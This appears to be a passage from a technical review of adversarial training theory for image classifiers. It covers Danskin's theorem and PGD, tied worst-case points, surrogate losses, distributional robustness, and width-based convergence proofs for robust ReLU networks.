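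*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies the formula to the sum over a training set. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients at the worst points, so if the worst points are unique and the network is smooth, Algorithm 1 with the exact adversary is ordinary gradient descent on the worst-case robust training loss.

### What ReLU networks and approximate attacks break

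The perturbation sets satisfy the compactness condition because balls and caps are closed and bounded, but ReLU networks violate the differentiability condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training will never encounter the points without a gradient, because they have measure zero.

That reply would be convincing for randomly chosen points, but an exact adversary can systematically pick points on the creases. Wherever the network is linear, a convex loss is convex in the input, and a convex function can't have a maximum inside a region unless it is constant there. On a full ball, the worst point therefore lies on the ball's boundary or on a crease, unless the loss is constant around it.

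In the width-three network with the spike, the loss is highest at a kink. For the input 0 with label 0 and ρ = 0.025, this is at 0.02, where the second neuron, max(vx − 0.02, 0) with v = 1, switches on. With the attacked input fixed at 0.02, raising v lowers the loss at a rate of 4, but lowering v has no effect, so the loss has no gradient in v there. The maximum loss, however, is smooth in v. The peak moves to 0.02/v and has height 2/v − 1, so the slope at v = 1 is −2. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to 0 and would leave v unchanged. PGD would probably stop slightly to one side of the kink and give a slope of about 0 or −4.

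*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of the theorem for losses that are not differentiable everywhere, but it still requires an optimal attack point. In the paper's small ReLU example, a suboptimal point gives a gradient of zero, so training can't proceed.

PGD often ends at a local maximum, and Mądry and colleagues give a second argument for this case. They restrict the adversary to a region in which the local maximum is the highest point and apply the theorem there. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but the loss may still rise elsewhere in the perturbation set. On the circle with label 0.42, PGD from the original input finds the end at 40.05 degrees. A gradient step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss there from 0.243 to 0.233 but raises it at the other end from 0.269 to 0.277. The worst-case loss therefore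 rises, even though each end has a well-defined gradient and the worst point is unique.

Seidman and colleagues treat this kind of error as noise in the weight gradient and bound it by how far the attack is from optimal. The bound requires the network to be smooth and the loss to be strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at some minimum rate. Both assumptions exclude ReLU networks, which are not smooth and whose losses curve upwards or are linear between creases.

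### When two worst points tie

The earlier tie between the two ends of an arc showed that even an exact adversary doesn't guarantee progress. The reason is easier to see with only two weights. Suppose the gradients at the two worst points are (1, 1) and (1, −2). The table gives the change in each loss per unit of step size, treating the losses as linear.

| Direction of the step | Change at the first point | Change at the second point | Change in the maximum |
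|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first gradient, (−1, −1) | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Against the second gradient, (−1, 2) | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Whichever point the adversary returns, the gradient step raises the maximum. A smaller learning rate only makes the rise smaller.

The direction (−1, 0) works because it accounts for both points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that, for losses convex in the weights, the weighted averages in the general form of Danskin's theorem are the subgradients of the maximum. Subgradients replace the gradient at a kink. Here they form the line segment from (1, 1) to (1, −2). The shortest vector on it is (1, 0), two-thirds of the first gradient plus one-third of the second. Stepping against this vector lowers the maximum fastest for a given step length.

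Mądry and colleagues claim the contrary, but their proof contains a mistake. They show that the slope of F in the direction of the gradient is positive. The slope in the opposite direction would then be negative if F were differentiable, but at a kink F can rise in both directions. In the example, F rises at a rate of 2 along (1, 1) and 1 along (−1, −1).

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, followed their counterexample with an alternative called Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* explains that the method collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues found this early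 gain in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. For ReLU networks with batch normalization, PGD still worked better, and they say current theory can't explain why.

Mądry and colleagues seem not to have published a reply. Their original paper does contain a practical defence, since it reports that the loss against PGD fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This shows that training steps usually help against the training attack, but the worst-case loss could behave differently. They also found that PGD reaches many separate local maxima with similar losses, which suggests that near-ties may be common.

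Training can converge even if the loss occasionally rises. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that subgradient methods still apply when several perturbed inputs tie for the highest loss. If the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear model, a small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to every minimizer, even if the loss rises. Neural networks lack this guarantee because their worst-case loss is generally not convex in the weights.

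### Maximizing the loss or maximizing the errors

A classifier's users usually care whether its answers are right, but the number of errors jumps as the weights change and gives no useful gradient. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute, or surrogate, such as cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2, cross-entropy is at least 1 wherever the classifier errs, so it is an upper bound on the error. Robey and colleagues argue that an upper bound suits the developer, who wants to lower the error, but is wrong for the adversary, because raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise the error.

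Their worked example has three classes with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the two input entries. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the ℓ2 radius is 0.8.

| Point | Scores | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.552 | First |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | First |
| Highest wrong-class margin, (0.566, −0.434) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.920 | Third |

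The exact maximizer of cross-entropy is still classified correctly, although the ball contains an input that the classifier gets wrong. Cross-entropy is high at (0, −0.2) because the two wrong classes together have most of the probability, but neither is more probable than the correct class. The same failure occurs at every radius between 0.707, where the ball first reaches a misclassified point, and 1.

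Robey and colleagues propose that the adversary should maximize the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, over all allowed perturbations and all wrong classes. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes a misclassification, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The developer still minimizes cross-entropy at the perturbed point, so the two sides optimize different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. The method, called BETA, runs a separate attack for each wrong class, so CIFAR-10 requires nine attacks per image.

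The experimental support is mixed. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD under the usual 8/255 ℓ∞ cap, then attacked the version with the best validation result and the final version. The best version kept 45.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. On the final version, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 39.5% accuracy compared with 40.2% for BETA. They also trained with ten-step BETA and tested the results against APGD, a separate strong attack. The best versions had almost the same accuracy, 44.3% with BETA training and 44.4% with PGD training, but the final versions kept 44.1% and 42.6% respectively.

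Their theoretical conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong. Base-2 cross-entropy is at least 1 at every misclassified point, so its exact maximum over a perturbation set bounds the worst-case error there. If training brings that maximum below 1 (or below 0.693 with natural logarithms), the set contains no errors. In the three-class example the maximum is 0.970 in natural logarithms, which correctly does not rule out an error. The guarantee is lost when PGD replaces the exact maximum, because PGD may miss the highest loss.

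Mianjy and Arora raise a similar objection for binary classification in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. During the attack, they replace the logistic loss of the margin z, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with its reflection about the origin, −ln(1 + eᶻ). The reflected loss never exceeds 0, so it is a lower bound on the error.

With two classes, a single output and exact maximization, the attack can maximize the reflected loss instead of the logistic loss without changing the result. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so both are highest where the margin is lowest. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, the one with the lowest margin does. The gradients with respect to the input also point the same way, so a PGD attack with normalized steps would follow the same path for both losses. Without normalization, the steps can differ greatly in size. At a margin of 5, the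 slope has magnitude 0.007 for the logistic loss and 0.993 for the reflected loss. Mianjy and Arora use unnormalized steps, and the reflection lets them prove that the attack converges. In their experiments, it had no significant effect on the trained networks' performance.

The regression losses of Zhang and colleagues can bring the mismatch back even with two classes, because they penalize outputs above the label as well as below it. Suppose the label is 1 and the outputs in the cap range from −0.1 to 3.2. Under absolute loss, the point with output 3.2 has the highest loss, 2.2, even though its sign is correct. The point with output −0.1 is misclassified but has a loss of only 1.1. Once the worst-case loss is below 1, no errors remain, so the mismatch matters only before training has succeeded.

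### A limit per example or a limit on average

The saddle-point problem sets the same perturbation limit for every example. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) instead limit the average transport cost over all the moves. Their adversary replaces the whole data distribution with one nearby in Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average transport cost of moving one distribution onto the other. They write ρ for the limit on this distance, but this report uses B because ρ already has two other uses.

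Suppose the average squared distance may be at most 0.01. With 100 training examples, the adversary may move every input by 0.1, or move one input by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. This adversary is therefore at least as strong as one limited to 0.1 per example, and may be much stronger on a few vulnerable inputs.

Optimizing over distributions sounds harder than attacking each input, but Sinha and colleagues use a duality result to split the problem into separate attacks:

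$$\sup_{W_c(P,\hat P)\le B}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma B+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\tilde x}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x),y_i)-\gamma\,c(\tilde x,x_i)\big]\Big\}$$

Here P̂ is the training set treated as a distribution, W_c is the Wasserstein distance and c is the transport cost. The number γ sets the weight of the distance penalty, as in the penalized attacks of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. In practice, Sinha and colleagues fix γ and train against penalized attacks, so they cannot set the exact budget.

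For the earlier linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 5 and the logistic loss, an adversary limited to 0.2 per example moves every input by 0.2. With c equal to half the squared distance and γ = 25, the adversary instead moves examples with lower margins farther. It moves an example with margin −5 by 0.20 and one with margin 0 by 0.13, but it moves one with margin 5, which the model already classifies safely, by only 0.001.

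The penalty also fixes the gradient problems. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is larger than its greatest curvature, each penalized attack problem is strongly concave. It then has a single worst point, so ties can't occur, and gradient ascent finds that point quickly. The point moves gradually as the weights change, and the gradient at the exact worst point is the true gradient of the penalized objective. For the linear classifier, the curvature is at most 6.25, so γ = 25 is easily large enough.

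If the attacks are exact, every choice of γ gives an upper bound on the loss under the average limit. With B = ρ²/2 and the same cost, this bound also applies to the worst-case robust training loss for balls of radius ρ. For a large radius, the term γB can make the bound too loose to be useful. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations. They claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

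## Convergence theorems for adversarial training

Two papers prove that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss if the network is wide enough. This isn't obvious, because a gradient step on a ReLU network can raise the worst-case loss even when the adversary finds the exact worst point. Both proofs compare the losses over a whole training run with the loss of one fixed robust network, and then show that such a network exists. They don't show that every step lowers the worst-case loss.

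In these bounds, O(z) means at most a constant times z, Ω(z) means at least a constant times z, Θ(z) means both, and poly(z) means some fixed polynomial in z. The papers leave most of the constants unspecified, so the bounds show how the required width grows but rarely give a number of neurons.

### The first theorem and its projection step

Gao and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in 2019. Their Theorem 4.1 covers ReLU networks with H trained layers of m neurons each, and it allows any attack. The weights of each layer must stay within a distance R/√m of their random starting values, so after every gradient step the algorithm moves any weights that have left this region back to its nearest point. PGD uses a similar projection on the input.

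Suppose the width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and also at least of order d². After about R²H²/ε² steps, with high probability,

$$\min_{t}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(f_{W^{(t)}}\big)\ \le\ \min_{W\ \text{in the region}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f_W)+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the lowest robust training loss reached at any step against the training adversary. The right side is the lowest worst-case loss of any network in the region, plus ε. Training therefore does almost as well as the best robust network nearby, but if all the nearby networks are poor, the result may be poor too. A larger R brings more networks into the region, but doubling R multiplies the required width by 512, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only hurt their bound.

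Developers don't use this projection step. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues prove a similar result without it, with a width of order R⁴/ε². Their analysis works while the weights stay within 3R of their starting values. The weights start within R of the comparison network, and as long as the current loss is well above that network's worst-case loss, gradient steps bring them closer to it, apart from small errors. To get more than 3R from their starting values, the weights would have to be at least 2R from the comparison network, which can't happen unless an earlier step had already reached the low loss. Gao and colleagues conjecture that deep networks don't need the projection either.

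### Why the first width bound is exponential

To get a small loss, and not just a loss close to the best one nearby, Gao and colleagues also need a robust network near the starting weights. They first look for a robust function among those that an infinitely wide network can represent through small weight changes, and then approximate it with finitely many neurons. For most activations, they assume that a robust function exists. For the squared ReLU, they derive an explicit width of order

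$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,d+1}}\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

times a constant that depends on the data. With ε = 0.1, the first factor is 10⁷⁸⁵ for MNIST and 10³⁰⁷³ for CIFAR-10.

The exponent comes from the need to control the error at every point. The underlying approximation result controls only the average squared error over the sphere. If the error exceeds ε at a single point, it stays above ε/2 in a cap whose radius is proportional to ε, because both functions change at a bounded rate. In high dimensions, such a cap covers a tiny share of the sphere, proportional to ε^(d−1), and adds only about ε^(d+1) to the average. The average squared error must be smaller than this contribution to rule out the cap.

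### The capacity that robust fitting requires

Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on VC dimension that applies to every training method. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their Theorem 6.1 shows that this dimension is at least Ω(nd) if, for any n inputs more than 2ρ apart and any labels ±1, the class contains a classifier that gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius ρ around each input.

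The proof places n/2 clusters far apart. Each cluster has d points, one shifted slightly from the cluster's centre along each axis. However these points are labelled, a plane through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones, and a ball of radius ρ on each side of the plane contains all the points with that label. This gives n separate balls. By assumption, some classifier in the class labels all the balls correctly, and so labels all nd/2 points correctly. The VC dimension of the class is therefore at least nd/2, which is 76.8 million for CIFAR-10. Without the robustness requirement, a four-layer network with O(n) weights can fit any n points, and its VC dimension is only O(n log n).

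The bound applies to classes that can handle every well-separated dataset with every labelling, so a much smaller class may suffice for a particular dataset. The bound also requires less width than the convergence theorems do. A two-layer network has about md weights, and at fixed depth, the VC dimension is at most proportional to the number of weights times its logarithm. The bound therefore only requires a width of roughly n, up to a logarithmic factor.

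### The separability condition

Zhang and colleagues removed both the exponential dependence on d and the projection step for two-layer ReLU networks. In return, they assume that the training inputs are well separated. Any two of them must be at least δ apart, and the theorem uses a positive number γ with

$$\gamma\le\delta(\delta-2\rho)$$

So δ must exceed 2ρ, which keeps the perturbation sets from touching. The formula comes from the inner products that measure distance in 𝒳. A perturbed version of x_j lies within ρ of x_j, so its inner product with x_j is at least 1 − ρ²/2. It lies at least δ − ρ from every other training input, so its inner product with any of those is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The gap between the two thresholds is

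$$\frac{(\delta-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{2}=\frac{\delta(\delta-2\rho)}{2}$$

A robust network has to tell these two cases apart, and a wider gap makes that easier.

The separability condition covers every pair of inputs, including pairs with the same label, so two copies of one photograph give δ = 0 and leave no positive γ. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, let the perturbation sets of same-label inputs overlap. Zhang and colleagues checked the nearest-neighbour distances of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images and concluded that probably only a very small fraction are too close to another image. A developer could remove those images and count them as errors.

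The distances depend on how the images are scaled. Dividing the pixel values by 64, as in the earlier padding example, divides both distances by 64 and γ by about 4,096. Suppose two photographs of equal length are 10 apart in the original pixel values, and the radius is 1.74. After scaling, δ is 0.156, ρ is 0.027 and 1/γ is about 63. Dividing by the length of the longest photograph in the dataset instead would give a better value.

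### The theorem of Zhang and colleagues

The hidden layer's random starting weights and biases have variance 1/m, as before, and each output coefficient a_r starts at m^(−1/3) or −m^(−1/3) at random. Theorem 4.1 of Zhang and colleagues states that for a γ-separable training set and any ε between 0 and 1, there are numbers

$$M_0=\mathrm{poly}\big(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\big),\qquad R=\mathrm{poly}\big((n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}\big)$$

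such that every network of width m ≥ M₀, trained by Algorithm 1 with

$$T=\Theta(R^2/\varepsilon^2)\ \text{steps},\qquad \eta=\Theta(\varepsilon\,m^{-1/3}),$$

satisfies

$$\min_{t\le T}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(f_{W^{(t)}}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))) over the random start. The adversary A may be any ρ-bounded rule.

The word "polynomial" is accurate only when γ is fixed, because 1/γ is in the exponent. The table uses ρ = 0.05, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1.

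| Minimum distance δ | γ | 1/γ | (n/ε)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 50 | 10²⁸⁵ |
| 0.11 | 0.0011 | 909 | 10⁵¹⁸¹ |

The first row gives the typical distance between random points of 𝒳 in high dimensions. But δ is the minimum distance over all pairs, so a single close pair determines the bound for the whole dataset.

The bound still has 1/γ in its exponent when there is no adversary. At δ = 0.2 and ρ = 0, 1/γ is 25, whereas bounds for standard training are polynomial in 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues call this a weakness of their construction and hope for a bound that reduces to the standard one as ρ approaches zero.

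### Training stays close to a linear problem

The first part of the proof shows that the network behaves almost like a function that is linear in its weights. Each neuron's weight vector moves at most R/m^(2/3) from its starting value. That is a tiny distance in a wide network, but m neurons with coefficients of size m^(−1/3) can together change the output by up to

$$m\cdot m^{-1/3}\cdot R\,m^{-2/3}=R$$

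Zhang and colleagues compare the network with a "pseudo-network" in which the starting weights decide whether each neuron is on:

$$g_W(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\big\langle w_r-w_r^{(0)},x\big\rangle\,\mathbb{1}\big\{\langle w_r^{(0)},x\rangle+b_r\ge0\big\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only changes to the input, not training, can switch neurons on or off. An adversary that can switch nearly every neuron is no obstacle, because its changes also switch neurons in the pseudo-network.

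The two networks differ mainly at neurons that training has switched. At a given input, a neuron's starting total is a normal random number of typical size √(2/m). Training can switch the neuron only if this total is at most R/m^(2/3) in size, which happens with probability of order R/m^(1/6). About R·m^(5/6) neurons can therefore switch, and each contributes at most order R/m to the difference. The total is

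$$|f_W(x)-g_W(x)|\le O\big(R^2/m^{1/6}\big)$$

The starting network's output doesn't invalidate this bound, because its random signs nearly cancel. With R = 1 and a trillion neurons, training can switch about 0.6% of them at a given input, and the difference is of order 0.01. Halving this difference requires 64 times as many neurons.

Adversarial training needs this bound to hold simultaneously at every point of 𝒳, because the adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the weights. A grid fine enough to represent 𝒳 has about exp(O(d log m)) points. In earlier proofs for standard training, the failure probability at each point was too large for a union bound over this many points unless the width was exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that the failure probability is at most exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), so its sum over the grid is small once m is somewhat larger than d³. They then show that neither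 network's output changes much between neighbouring grid points.

### Online gradient descent bounds the regret

The second part treats training as a repeated game, an idea Gao and colleagues introduced to this problem. In round t, the adversary builds a dataset, which defines a loss function 𝓛ₜ of the weights. The learner incurs the loss 𝓛ₜ(W⁽ᵗ⁾) and takes a gradient step. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total that some fixed weights W* would have incurred on the same datasets.

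If each 𝓛ₜ is convex in the weights, a short calculation bounds the regret. Convexity gives

$$\mathcal{L}_t(W^{(t)})-\mathcal{L}_t(W^*)\le\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(W^{(t)}),\,W^{(t)}-W^*\big\rangle$$

and expanding the squared distance to W* after a step gives

$$\|W^{(t+1)}-W^*\|^2=\|W^{(t)}-W^*\|^2-2\eta\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_t,\,W^{(t)}-W^*\big\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\|^2$$

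A step on which the learner does much worse than W* therefore brings the weights closer to W*, and the weights can't keep getting closer forever. If the starting distance is D and no gradient is longer than G, summing over T steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}_t(W^{(t)})-\mathcal{L}_t(W^*)\big]\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

For the wide network, D² is at most R²/m^(1/3) and G² is at most m^(1/3). Setting η = ε/m^(1/3) and T = R²/ε² makes each term on the right ε/2, which explains the step size and the number of steps in the theorem. The pseudo-network's loss is convex in the weights. The network's own loss isn't exactly convex, but the first part of the proof bounds the difference between the two.

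The earlier linear model on the circle needs no such approximation. Its starting weights are (1, 0, 0), and the weights (0, 0, 2) have zero worst-case loss, so D² = 5. Every input has length 1, so G = 1. With η = 0.1 and 500 steps, the average loss against any adversary is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

Nothing in this argument requires the worst-case loss to fall at each step, so tied worst points do no harm. The adversary may also be weak or erratic, and its choices may jump as the weights change. However, W* has to do well on every dataset the adversary might build. Its loss on each of them is at most its worst-case loss, so

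$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(f_{W^{(t)}}\big)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}^*}(f_{W^*})+\varepsilon$$

For this part alone, the appendix of Zhang and colleagues gives a width of order

$$\max\Big\{n^8,\ \big(Rn/\varepsilon\big)^{24/11},\ \big(R^2/\varepsilon\big)^{24}\Big\}$$

For n = 50,000, n⁸ is about 4 × 10³⁷. The derivation also drops a factor of T when it adds up the gradient errors. Restoring that factor replaces n⁸ with (nR²/ε²)⁸, which is larger but still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

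### A polynomial gives a robust network

The last part of the proof constructs W*. Zhang and colleagues start from the function

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q\big(\langle x_i,x\rangle\big)$$

where q is a polynomial that approximates a step. It is close to 1 when the inner product is at least 1 − ρ²/2, and close to 0 when the inner product is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. At a perturbed version of x_j, the j-th term is therefore close to y_j and the others nearly vanish. If q is accurate to ε/(3n), the n errors add up to at most ε/3.

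A polynomial can't jump, so a narrow gap between the thresholds requires a high degree. Zhang and colleagues use a degree of at most

$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\varepsilon}$$

For n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 300 at δ = 1.22 and about 20,000 at δ = 0.2. The paper cites an earlier lower bound by Eremenko and Yuditskii that nearly matches the best known degree, so a better polynomial wouldn't help much.

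Next, they turn the polynomial into a pseudo-network. A lemma by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang expresses a polynomial of ⟨x_i, x⟩ as an average over infinitely many random neurons, each on or off according to its random weights. Zhang and colleagues replace this average with a finite one by dividing the m neurons into n groups, each of which reproduces the term for one training example. This adds an error of at most ε/3, and for a wide enough network, moving from the pseudo-network to the real one adds at most another ε/3.

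The polynomial's coefficients may be as large as order 2^(6D), and random averages can reproduce coefficients that large only with an enormous number of neurons. The construction uses more than 2^(12D), which is about 10¹⁰⁷⁸ at δ = 1.22 in the CIFAR-10 example, even though 1/γ is only 0.73. The improvement over Gao and colleagues is therefore in how the width grows with d, and for an input as small as an MNIST image, the network may be no smaller than theirs. Because the proof is loose, these widths are very weak evidence of how wide a network needs to be in practice.

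### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the lowest loss over all T steps, so the final network may be worse than an earlier one. A developer who records the robust training loss at each step can keep the best version. The proof bounds the average loss, which is a slightly stronger result. If that average is at most ε, at least half of the steps have a loss of at most 2ε.

The guarantee applies only to the training examples, and the proof can't easily be extended to new inputs because of how its comparison function f* behaves. Near each training input, f* is close to that input's label, but at a point at least δ − ρ from all the training inputs, it is close to zero whatever the correct label is. Training may find a network that does better on new inputs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

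The guarantee also applies only to the adversary A used in training. If A returns every input unchanged, the theorem covers standard training and implies no robustness. If A is a seven-step PGD attack, at least one of the networks from training has a low loss against that attack with the same settings. Gao and colleagues ask whether the loss is also low against a larger family of attacks but leave the question open. The bound applies directly to the worst-case robust training loss only if A is the worst-case adversary A*, which is generally infeasible to compute. An approximate adversary would be enough if its loss were always within, say, 0.05 of the maximum, since the worst-case loss would then be at most ε + 0.05. The theorem doesn't help establish that PGD meets this condition.

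### Cheaper steps with a shifted ReLU

A step of Algorithm 1 on a two-layer network takes time proportional to mnd, which makes training slow at such widths. In *A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm*, Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024) try to reduce this time by skipping inactive neurons. They use a shifted ReLU, which outputs the neuron's total if it exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A tree data structure stores the weight vectors and, given an attacked input, returns the neurons whose totals exceed τ without checking every neuron. The algorithm computes outputs and gradients only for those neurons, then replaces their old weights in the tree with the new ones.

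The stated time per step is of order m^(1−Θ(1/d))·nd, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is large, this grows only slightly more slowly than mnd. One of the two versions of the data structure takes time of order m^(1−1/⌊d/2⌋) to search m neurons, plus the time to list the active ones. For padded CIFAR-10 inputs and a trillion neurons, that saves about 2% of the time needed to check every neuron, before counting the overhead of the tree. The analysis also leaves out the time the adversary takes to find its attacks.

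There is a more basic problem in how the two halves of the paper fit together. The convergence theorems assume a threshold of order 1/m. A neuron's starting total has typical size √(2/m), so a threshold that low leaves about half of the neurons active. To count the active neurons, Gao, Qin and colleagues instead set τ = K/m^(3/5), where K plays the role of R, and obtain the bound

$$2m\exp\!\Big(-\frac{K^2}{4\,m^{1/5}}\Big)$$

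This is much smaller than m only if K² is much larger than m^(1/5). But their approximation error is of order K²/m^(1/10), so convergence requires K² to be much smaller than m^(1/10). With m = 10²⁰ and K² = 100, the bound on active neurons is 1.995m, more than the network has. As stated, the theorems therefore don't establish both fast steps and convergence for the same network.

### Guarantees for PGD itself

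None of these results shows that PGD finds good attacks. Mianjy and Arora prove such a guarantee for two-layer networks with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a constant c between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to 0. They measure an attack by the size of the logistic loss's slope, 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the margin after the attack. This is close to 1 for a confident error and exactly 1/2 on the decision boundary. If a sufficiently strong attack exists, its slope is at most twice that of the attack PGD finds, plus a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of PGD steps. Because of the factor of two, PGD may end at a margin of up to about 1.1, where the classifier is still right, even if the best attack only just causes an error.

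"Sufficiently strong" is also a demanding condition. When the trained weights are scaled to total length 1 and the output coefficients are scaled so that the output changes by at most the distance the input moves, the theorem requires an attack that pushes the margin to −2ρ(1 − c) or below. An attack of length ρ can lower the margin by at most ρ, so if c is less than 1/2, the network must already misclassify the original input. The guarantee then covers no case in which the attack causes the error. A corollary lets the required margin approach zero by shrinking the output coefficients, but this shrinks all the outputs in the same proportion, so the condition remains just as demanding. The condition disappears only for c = 1, where the network is linear.

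A lemma in the same proof is more useful. It assumes that some linear classifier separates the two classes with margin s greater than ρ, and it applies to any attack of length at most ρ. At some step of training, the average of 1/(1 + eᶻ) on new attacked examples is then at most ε in expectation. Every error contributes at least 1/2 to this average, so the error rate under that attack is at most 2ε. If the attack is the exact worst case, this bounds the true robust error on new data. The lemma holds for any width and any bounded starting weights.

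For the linear case with exact labels, inputs of length at most 1, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 70,000 training steps at ρ = 0.05 and 11 million at ρ = 0.45, with one new example per step. Mianjy and Arora concede that linearly separable data doesn't require a neural network, but they knew of no earlier guarantee even for this case.

### Noisy labels

Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a network that fits them robustly has to give the wrong answer throughout each mislabelled example's perturbation set. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, show that such a network can still classify new attacked examples well. Their data come from two clusters centred at μ and −μ, a small share of the labels may be wrong, and they train against the exact worst-case adversary with ℓ2 balls. Under their assumptions, the worst-case robust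 training loss approaches zero even with the wrong labels included. For moderate radii, the error on new attacked examples is close to the share of wrong labels, which is nearly the best possible.

The result requires very high-dimensional data, with the number of input entries d at least a constant times n² log n and at least a constant times n‖μ‖². For n = 50,000, n² alone is 2.5 billion, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. Wang and colleagues suggest that medical data, where a few patients each have a very long record, is a better match. The assumptions also make examples typically much farther apart than the radius. The radius can't exceed ‖μ‖, which is at most of order √(d/n), while two random examples are typically at least of order √d apart. Fitting a wrongly labelled example therefore affects few other inputs.

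### Which features the network learns

A low robust training loss doesn't explain why standard training fails to produce a robust network. For a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters, standard training and ℓ2-bounded adversarial training both tend towards the boundary with the largest margin, so standard training already gives a robust classifier. Li and Li (2024) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that this doesn't match practice, and they construct a model of images in which the two methods lead to different networks.

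In this model, each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong "robust" feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak "non-robust" feature that looks almost like noise. Each robust feature is much larger than each weak one, but the weak features have the larger total when the sizes are raised to a suitable power and summed. For example, with one robust patch of size 10 and 2,000 weak patches of size 1, the cubes sum to 1,000 for the robust feature and 2,000 for the weak one. In the small convolutional network that Li and Li study, standard gradient descent then learns mainly the weak feature. An adversary can erase that feature by changing each patch by about 1, and can also replace it with the weak feature of another class.

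The same attack hardly affects the robust patch. Reducing it from 10 to 9 lowers its cube from 1000 to 729, while the weak patches drop to zero. Li and Li prove that training on attacked images strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. Their analysis focuses on ℓ∞ limits and a single gradient step per attack, though they state that it extends to ℓ2. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that features are orthogonal and each patch contains only one.

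### Whether networks near their starting weights are realistic

The theorems of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues describe networks whose weights barely move during training, which is called the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, a neuron's weight vector starts with length about √(d/m), and training moves it by at most a fraction R/(√d·m^(1/6)) of that length. The network is then essentially a linear model on fixed random features, and training only changes how it combines them. Practical networks are far narrower than the theorems require, so they are not guaranteed to stay in this regime. If Li and Li are right that adversarial training works by changing which features a network learns, an analysis in the lazy regime leaves out the most important part of how it works.

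Wang and colleagues go further, citing work from 2022 to say that the lazy regime has been proven to be at odds with robustness. That can't be true without qualification, because Zhang and colleagues construct a network with weights near their starting values and a worst-case robust training loss of at most ε. The negative result must therefore involve weights that move less, or inputs away from the training set. A network could resist every attack on its training examples and still be easy to attack elsewhere, and f* is such a function.

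In partial reply, Gao and colleagues say they believe that real data, which may have far fewer underlying dimensions than pixels, need a much smaller R than their proof requires. They have no theorem to support this, but it is plausible because the proofs must cover every well-separated dataset with arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their result "may serve as an explanation" for the small losses seen in practice.

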